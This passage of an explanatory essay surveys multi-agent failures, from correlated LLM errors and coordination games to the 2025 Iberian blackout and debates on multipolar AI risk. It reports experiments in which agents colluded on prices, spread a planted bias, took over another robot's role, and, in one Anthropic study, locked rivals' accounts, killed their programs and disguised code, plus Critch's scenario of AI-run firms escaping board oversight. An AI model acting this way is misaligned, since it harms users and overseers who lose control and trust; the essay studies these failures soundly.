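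Using models from different developers may help less than hoped. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 42 per cent of the time in one collection of tests and 60 per cent in another, about double the baseline or more. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions whose outcomes were already known, and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. Overlapping training text is a likely reason, though similar designs and fine-tuning could contribute, and the models may have seen some of the outcomes in training.

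Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested mixed groups of agents in *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems*. The agents reviewed computer code, job applications and scientific papers over several rounds, reading one another's opinions between rounds. Reviewing code together reduced security flaws overall but made certain flaws more common. Neither mixing model families nor repeating the process with new random draws removed the agents' shared blind spots.

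When agents reason alike, it is a particular problem if only some of them should act. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) had three or four models repeatedly decide whether to request a resource that could serve only one or two of them. A model gained a point if it requested when there was room or held back when there was not, and otherwise lost one. Demand exceeded capacity in 53.8 per cent of rounds with smaller models and 72.5 per cent with larger ones. If each agent had requested at random, just often enough for average demand to equal capacity, the figure would have been 26 or 31 per cent, depending on the set-up.

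Mori and Johnson attribute the excess to the models' similar reasoning about the same history, but the scoring rule can explain much of it. In a game with three players and room for one, suppose each player makes a request with probability $p$. Requesting is rewarded if both others hold back, which has probability $(1-p)^2$. Holding back is rewarded if both others request, which has probability $p^2$. A player is indifferent when $p$ is one half, and demand then exceeds capacity half the time. With four players and room for two, the same calculation gives 57 per cent. Independent players who care only about their own score would therefore do about as badly as the smaller models. The larger models did worse, although the comparison between sizes did not control for every other difference.

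Copies of a model may also fail to agree when agreement would help. Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, used a game in which one player sees a cat or a dog and the other has to guess which. A correct guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one costs 10. The first player can switch a light on or off for free, or pay 5 points to let the other player see the animal. If the players give the light the same meaning with probability $p$, signalling earns

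$$10p - 10(1-p) = 20p - 10$$

on average. This beats the certain 5 points from paying only if $p$ is above three quarters, so players who have never agreed on a code should pay.

Many of the strongest models used the light anyway. Gemini 3 Pro took "on" to mean a cat and GPT-5.2 took it to mean a dog, and each described its choice as natural. Gemini's choice was consistent, so its copies interpreted one another's signals correctly. GPT-5.2 paid in about 75 per cent of cases, but in only about 5 per cent when the researchers told it that its partner was an identical copy. It then nearly always switched the light on, whichever animal it saw, so its partner could not use the light to identify the animal. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B, mostly paid in the original game, but they also paid less often when told that their partner was a copy.

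### What the agents have read

Ganesh and colleagues found that the text agents exchange could spread a fault and preserve it. The researchers had four agents score job applicants and gave one agent hidden instructions to favour stereotypical candidates. The other three began to show the same bias and kept it after the researchers removed that agent. Their weights had not changed, so the bias must have survived in the text they had read. This is a failure of in-context adaptation, and deleting the discussion should end it.

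*Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) covers a much wider range of failures, 15 in total, mostly with only a few runs of each. In one experiment, five agents prepared a medical treatment plan in sequence, and the third, in the role of a senior doctor, always recommended the wrong treatment. The last two agents rejected that advice in all ten runs. When their instructions described the doctor as highly experienced, while warning that experts can be wrong, they followed the advice in all ten. The sequence of agents stayed the same, so the change in wording caused the different result.

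Another of their experiments suggests that the way agents are organized can cause failures. When GPT-4o worked alone, it always asked the user to clarify an ambiguous request. When it had to turn the request into tasks for other agents, it never asked, across four scenarios with three runs each. It chose one interpretation, and later agents acted on it. The choice of model mattered more in a simulated warehouse where a packing robot lost points while idle. Gemini 2.5 Flash took over the picking robot's job in nine of ten runs, and GPT-4o-mini never did.

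Some traps require little intelligence, as a test with shared computing power shows. Five agents can each request between 2 and 8 units from a server that has 20. If the total requested, $X$, is more than 20, each agent receives its request multiplied by $(20/X)^2$. Everyone receives 4 units if all of them ask for 4, but only 2 if all of them ask for 8. Yet each agent gets the most for itself by asking for 8, whatever the others request. If the others ask for 4, for example, it receives $8 \times (20/24)^2$, or about 5.6 units. A simple planner would also ask for 8. Huang and colleagues found that telling agents to put the whole system first reduced the excess requests but did not end them.

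Frozen models can also keep prices up. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell the same product, with equal costs, and told each to maximise its own profit. With a private channel, the agents had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any direct channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public list. A fixed program that matches prices could do this too, so the result does not require the kind of learning seen in Q-learners. Anthropic calls it collusion, but identical prices alone do not prove that, because sellers with equal costs also end up at the same price when they compete hard. The gap between price and cost would be better evidence.

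In a similar market, Huang and colleagues let three sellers exchange messages. They counted a run as collusive if prices rose over ten rounds or stayed high. This happened in one of five runs with plain instructions, in none when the instructions also advised the sellers to value long-term returns, and in three when they added a patient personality. With so few runs, the differences could easily be due to chance. Neither experiment shows how much the sellers adapted to one another. Repeating the games with agents that see only the current prices would help, because those agents would have no record to adapt to.

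### Three languages for one program

One of Anthropic's experiments involved structure, training and in-context adaptation at once. Three copies of a Claude model had to rewrite the same Python program on a shared server, each in a different language, and none knew about the others at first. The agents soon took one another's work for deliberate interference. They locked one another's accounts, wrote scripts that kept shutting down rival programs, and disguised their own code as somebody else's.

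The arrangement made a conflict almost certain, because only one version could replace the original and the agents had enough control over the server to lock each other out. Two hand-written scripts with the same orders would also have kept overwriting each other, as some of Wikipedia's bots did. How the conflict ended depended on the model. Over 120 runs per model, copies of Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98 per cent, while conflicts between copies of the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 mostly ended by force or were never settled. Since the copies had the same orders and server in every run, this difference must come largely from training.

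In-context adaptation contributed to the truces. In many of them, the agents worked out during the run that the others had conflicting orders and were not hostile. Some then apologised in writing, removed their malicious code and asked for a human to intervene. The more capable Mythos models often locked the others out before agreeing to a truce, so greater capability did not always make the conflict less severe.

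The choice of model also made a large difference when agents had a common goal. Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents build a game together for 12 hours. In groups of 80, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code, but few became part of the game. Newer models got most of their changes accepted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview did so largely by keeping to their own files, which prevented clashes but meant they didn't cooperate, whereas Sonnet 5 also managed to work on shared files. Telling the agents to form teams, giving them fixed roles or appointing one of them chief executive made little difference to the games, which were all poor.

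Training can also make agents defer too readily to other agents. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson reports that OpenAI considers training models to work as another agent's subordinates an important cause of this deference.

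## How much harm can groups without learning do?

Most of the failures described so far were costly but brief. In 2010, share prices regained most of their losses within half an hour, and Amazon's cloud was working again the next afternoon. The harm was greater on 28 April 2025, when fixed rules helped bring down the power grids of Spain and Portugal. More than 50 million people lost electricity, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, which summarises the official European investigation.

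### Twenty-seven seconds in Spain

An overvoltage relay is a simple agent with a fixed policy. It measures the voltage at one point and disconnects equipment, such as a solar plant's transformer, if the voltage stays above a set level for a set time. This protects the equipment but can raise the voltage for everything still connected.

The reason is reactive power, which flows back and forth in an alternating-current grid without doing useful work. Equipment that supplies it raises the voltage nearby, and equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage. Many Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output. Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, express the relationship in a formula that amounts to

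$$Q = P\,\tan(\arccos \mathrm{pf})$$

where $P$ is the plant's output, $Q$ is the reactive power it absorbs, and pf is its power factor, a fixed setting. At a power factor of 0.98, $Q$ is about a fifth of $P$. If such plants reduce their output by 500 megawatts, they absorb about 100 megavars less reactive power, and the voltage rises. A plant that disconnects stops absorbing altogether, which can push the voltage past the next relay's limit.

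In the half hour before the blackout, power and frequency on the European grid twice began to swing. Operators in Spain and France calmed the swings by connecting more lines and reducing Spain's exports. These measures also raised the voltage, because lightly loaded lines supply reactive power. From 12:32, large renewable plants in Spain cut their output by about 500 megawatts, and voltages rose quickly.

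ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators, appointed an expert panel to investigate. The times below come from ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) and its early chronology (2025).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Plants near Granada disconnect (355 megawatts) |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect (727 megawatts) |
| 12:33:17 | Plants in five provinces begin to disconnect (928 megawatts) |
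| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The grid collapses |

The plants near Granada had been absorbing 165 megavars, so losing them pushed the voltage up elsewhere. Spain's upper limit was 435 kilovolts, and one of the last readings at Badajoz before the second loss was 434, according to Gouverneur (2025) in *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025*.

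As the grid lost generation, its frequency fell, and automatic systems disconnected customers to bring demand back in line with supply. These systems worked as designed but could not stop the collapse, because they responded to frequency while high voltage was driving the cascade. Disconnecting customers can raise the voltage further.

Restarting took much longer. Most power stations need outside electricity to start, so operators brought in power from France and Morocco and used the few plants that can start without it. In Portugal, two such plants started only at 16:11 and 17:26, after failed attempts. Operators finished restoring the transmission grid at 00:22 in Portugal and at about 04:00 in Spain. Power Magazine puts the longest outages at 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain.

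Officials attributed eight deaths to the blackout. Four involved makeshift light, heat or power, which can cause fires and carbon monoxide poisoning. The full toll was probably higher. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) compared deaths with the number expected from earlier years, allowing for temperature and other influences. It estimated 167 additional deaths in Spain on the day of the blackout and the two days after it, with a range of 28 to 300. It found no clear increase in Portugal, or in Spain over the whole week. Some very frail people may have died only a few days early, but the weekly estimate is too uncertain to rule out a net increase in deaths. *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) estimated 147 additional deaths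 in Spain over the same three days, with a range that includes zero.

### Rules, breaches and human decisions

Part of the blackout was an emergent failure, because some rules left no room for error even when everyone obeyed them. Spain let its 400-kilovolt grid run at up to 435 kilovolts at times, whereas the usual European limit is 420. Generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on their age. A relay with a legal setting could therefore disconnect a generator when the grid was at its highest permitted voltage. The renewable plants that absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output were also following Spanish rules.

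Other equipment failed to meet its own specification. The panel found relays set to trip below the required voltage, and some that disconnected plants instantly when a short delay would have let a brief peak pass. Several large conventional power stations provided the required reactive power less than 75 per cent of the time. The first disconnection, near Granada, is harder to classify. The voltage on the transmission grid there was only 417.9 kilovolts, but relays often measure the voltage on the plant's side of a transformer, where it can be relatively higher.

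People also made decisions that left the grid short of voltage control. Spanish operators manually switched shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power. They had disconnected some a few minutes earlier, when the swings lowered the voltage. At 12:32 about 58 per cent of the reactors' capacity was connected, and there was no time to connect the rest. A power station in Andalusia had also become unavailable the evening before. Another replaced it overnight, but in the morning the grid operator decided it did not need a replacement for the rest of the day.

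The panel found no single root cause, and nothing in the official account depends on a machine that learned. Its simulations suggest that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, so better planning might have been enough even with the same relays. More inertia, the energy stored in heavy spinning generators, would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronized with the rest of Europe.

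### Are some accidents normal?

The sociologist Charles Perrow would probably not have been surprised by such a combination of causes. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his work on the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, he argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that combine interactive complexity with tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot quickly understand. Tight coupling means that each step follows the last so closely that a disturbance spreads before anyone can contain it. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system is built, even if everyone is competent, and not because they are frequent.

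Perrow also doubted that more safety devices would solve the problem, because each device adds interactions of its own, as the Spanish relays did. The relays also fit his point that complexity and tight coupling call for opposite kinds of management. Complexity requires people on the spot who can investigate and improvise, while tight coupling requires central control and immediate, rehearsed responses.

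In 1984 Perrow classed power grids, like dams, as tightly coupled but fairly easy to understand. That description fits Spain's grid less well today. Many rooftop solar systems disconnected as the voltage rose, and grid operators could neither see nor control most of them.

Berkeley researchers Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts raised the main objection to Perrow's theory. From the 1980s they studied organisations that ran complex, tightly coupled systems with very few serious accidents, including air traffic control and US Navy aircraft carriers. On a carrier's flight deck, several people check the same thing, crews train constantly, and even a junior sailor can stop a landing. Whoever knows most about the problem at that moment makes the decision, whatever their rank. If organisations can run such systems safely, accidents depend on management as well as technology.

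Scott Sagan tested both views in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons, which had never caused an accidental war. He found many close calls, some caused by safety measures. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, a guard in Minnesota saw a figure, probably a bear, climbing a fence and set off a sabotage alarm. Faulty wiring at an airfield in Wisconsin turned the alarm into an order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer drove onto the runway and stopped them.

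Sagan thought the close calls favoured Perrow, but the story also shows people catching an error in time. Safety records are unlikely to settle the dispute, since a long run without accidents could come from good management or luck. For automated systems, it is more useful to ask whether people have time to act. The practices on aircraft carriers depend on someone noticing a problem and stopping the operation. Albustami and Taha cite the panel's finding that manual voltage control was too slow for the final 38 seconds in Spain. Good organisation could still have helped before then, by checking relay settings and keeping more reactors connected.

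### A war too fast to stop

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who worked on the Pentagon's policy for autonomous weapons, applied the lesson of the flash crash to armed forces in *Army of None* (2018). He warns of a "flash war", in which autonomous weapons on opposing sides react to one another and escalate a conflict before people can intervene. No such war has happened.

An invented example shows how two simple rules could produce one. Country A's defences return 1.5 shots for every shot they detect, and country B's return 0.8. B's rule looks cautious, because it always answers with less force than it receives. But one full exchange multiplies the number of shots by

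$$1.5 \times 0.8 = 1.2$$

so the fighting grows. If A fires one shot by mistake and an exchange takes two seconds, A is firing about 95 shots per exchange after 50 seconds. If A returned 1.2 shots instead, the loop gain would be 0.96 and the fighting would die down. Neither country can work out the loop gain from its own rule, and both have reasons to keep their rules secret.

No authority can pause two armies the way a stock exchange can pause trading for everyone, and Scharre's comparison with the flash crash is strongest on this point. It is weaker on the scale of the harm, because governments can decide what their automatic systems control. A system that follows a rule for shooting down drones runs out of ammunition, and an escalation that stays at that level may end before it becomes a war. The danger is much greater if a system following the same kind of rule can launch attacks on cities,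 or if commanders treat the first shots as the start of a deliberate attack.

Keeping people in the decision does not remove the danger either. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, describes two versions of a flash war in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021). In both, two countries deter each other by promising total retaliation. In the first version, a faulty detection system launches the attack itself. In the second, it misinforms people who have orders to retaliate, and they launch the attack. The war comes from the promise of retaliation as well as the fault, so replacing the machine with a person changes little. However, the second version assumes that the people follow their orders, and the officer on the runway in Wisconsin is a reason to doubt that.

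### Does it matter who carries out the steps?

The flash war illustrates what Critch calls a robust agent-agnostic process, one that tends to reach the same result whichever agents carry out its steps. He gives the example of a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up, and it hardly matters who walks in front.

Critch's longest story is about companies that hand their management to AI software because those slower to do so fall behind. The automated companies trade more and more with one another, governments lose track of what the companies are doing, and production eventually uses up resources that people need to survive. In another version, companies automate engineering before management. In a third, banks automate themselves to avoid being left behind. All three end in human extinction, because competition removes any company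 that holds back. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped Critch develop the idea, says the structure of the market explains such an outcome better than the actions of particular firms do.

Critch's variations are a kind of substitution test, but he only imagined carrying it out, so they illustrate his claim without providing evidence for it. The group of programs in his story also changes over time, since companies adopt new software and competition eliminates the slow ones.

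Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, replied that the story could happen only if the AI systems fail the people they are supposed to serve. A well-aligned system, one that does what its owner really wants, would warn the board of directors where events were heading and help it look for a way out. Other boards would get the same warning. Christiano also thinks that competition would put very little pressure on human values, because keeping people safe and comfortable would cost a small part of a rich economy's output. He imagines an owner who reinvests 95 per cent of income while everyone else reinvests 99 per cent. He estimates that this owner's share would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If the growth rate of wealth is proportional to the fraction of income reinvested, the loss is closer to a third, which strengthens his point.

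Critch answered that alignment is a matter of degree. In his story, a board meets regularly with its automated chief executive to correct the software's decisions. The meetings slow the company down, so the board stops holding them, though it wishes all companies would keep them. The software follows the board's instructions throughout. Christiano considers a system simply misaligned if it keeps its board satisfied while drifting from what the board wants, and he says alignment research exists to prevent this.

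Part of this disagreement is about the word "aligned", but Critch and Christiano also make different predictions. Critch expects companies to gain a significant advantage by giving up oversight, and expects attempts to agree on limits to fail without new research on cooperation. Christiano expects the advantage to be small if individual systems are well aligned, and thinks improving them is the easier way to reduce the risk.

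The drivers in Braess's example offer some support for Critch, because warning them that the new link slows everybody would not stop any of them from taking it. But good advice would help a few governments or very large companies more, because they can negotiate more easily than 4,000 drivers. Christiano's argument is therefore stronger for slow processes with a few powerful participants than for a conflict that lasts a minute, where a warning has to come before anyone switches the weapons on.

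An overvoltage relay cannot warn of a cascade, so Albustami and Taha designed a tool to predict one. For each event that might happen next, it calculates the voltage at every relay and predicts which relays would disconnect their plants. They tested it on several simulated grids, including one with 2,000 connection points that reproduced the mechanism of the Iberian blackout. The tool flagged every event that led to a second disconnection within the relays' reaction time. On a real grid, the tool would need data about relay settings that operators often lack, though it can identify where the data are insufficient.

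### What limits the damage

Fixed programs are easier to repair than agents that learn, because they do not work around the repair. If engineers raise a relay's voltage limit, it stays raised, whereas a learning pricing program might find another way to reach high prices after its owner blocked the first. Many fixed programs also fail in the same way whenever the same conditions return, so engineers can reproduce the failure and check that a repair works, although faults that depend on exact timing, like the one at Amazon, can be much harder to reproduce. People can also often switch the programs off, as the two colleagues on holiday could have done with their e-mail responders.

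A repeated failure is useful as a warning only if somebody acts on it. The relays in Spain would not have adapted to counter a repair, but people were slow to make one. EPRI, an American research institute for the electricity industry, describes frequent earlier disconnections in Spain caused by high voltage as symptoms of a systemic problem. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) reports that the grid operator had already noticed that the rules did not make renewable plants control voltage, and was waiting for the regulator to approve a change. The panel also found that the causes closely resembled those of a 2024 failure in south-eastern Europe.

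People also cannot switch everything off. A market can close for an afternoon, but switching off a power grid causes the harm that operators want to avoid. Phone networks, trains and traffic lights depended on the Spanish grid, and failed voice communications slowed the work of restoring it. Mild weather probably limited deaths. Konstantinoudis and Riou cite research linking the North American blackout of August 2003 to a 25 per cent rise in non-accidental deaths.

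Large numbers of identical programs add to the danger, even if each one controls very little. Suppose 100,000 houses have solar panels producing 3 kilowatts each, and every house has the same model of device, set to disconnect the panels at the same voltage. If they all disconnect, the grid loses 300 megawatts, nearly as much as was lost near Granada. In Spain, data from two manufacturers showed rooftop systems disconnecting as the transmission voltage rose. Even an easy correction to a setting is slow if somebody has to visit all 100,000 houses to make it.

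The possible harm therefore depends more on what the programs control, and how fast they act, than on how sophisticated they are. A fund can buy back what its program sold, but nobody can reverse a death or a missile strike. The blackout shows that groups dominated by fixed rules can disrupt tens of millions of lives and probably kill more than a hundred people. There are only scenarios for anything much worse, such as a flash war, and they are plausible mainly where governments connect fast automatic rules to very destructive weapons.

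### Official guidance in 2026

Governments have begun to publish guidance on failures that come from interaction. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, start from the problem that such failures can lie beyond the reach of any single organisation's controls. They distinguish three situations by how much governance the agents share:

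- Singular governance: one organisation controls every agent, as in a company's own warehouse.
- Federated governance: several organisations use a shared environment under agreed rules, as sellers do in an online marketplace.
- Open environments: agents meet on public infrastructure, such as the internet, with no central authority.

Reid and colleagues advise an organisation to work out which situation it is in before deciding whether to deploy its agents and which controls to use. The more open the situation, the more the organisation has to rely on shared rules and public infrastructure. Reid and colleagues also identify risks for governments that nobody is currently in a position to control, but they make no policy recommendations.

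The guidance covers only agents built on language models that repeatedly plan, act and observe the result, so it excludes relays, simple repricers and trading programs with fixed rules. Reid and colleagues do not claim that their framework extends to other kinds of AI agent. The three situations would still fit fixed programs well, because an organisation's power to change another's agent does not depend on whether that agent learns. The Spanish grid was a federated system, with many owners connected under common rules. Reid and colleagues associate new failures in such systems with conflicting incentives. Spain had some conflicting incentives, since power stations faced no financial penalty for providing too little reactive power, but the voltages it permitted were unsafe even when owners followed every rule.

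The blackout panel recommends more specific measures, including keeping Spain's grid below 420 kilovolts, making generators respond to voltage, checking relay settings, and investigating every unexpected disconnection, even when it does no harm. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) notes that the technology for these measures already exists. But the recommendations are voluntary, and the panel is not responsible for monitoring whether anyone follows them.

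The panel also wants automatic controls to switch the shunt reactors. The controls would act much faster than people, but they would also be new agents with fixed rules, all responding to the same grid. If too many respond at once or too late, they could make the voltage swing, so engineers will have to test them together as well as one at a time.
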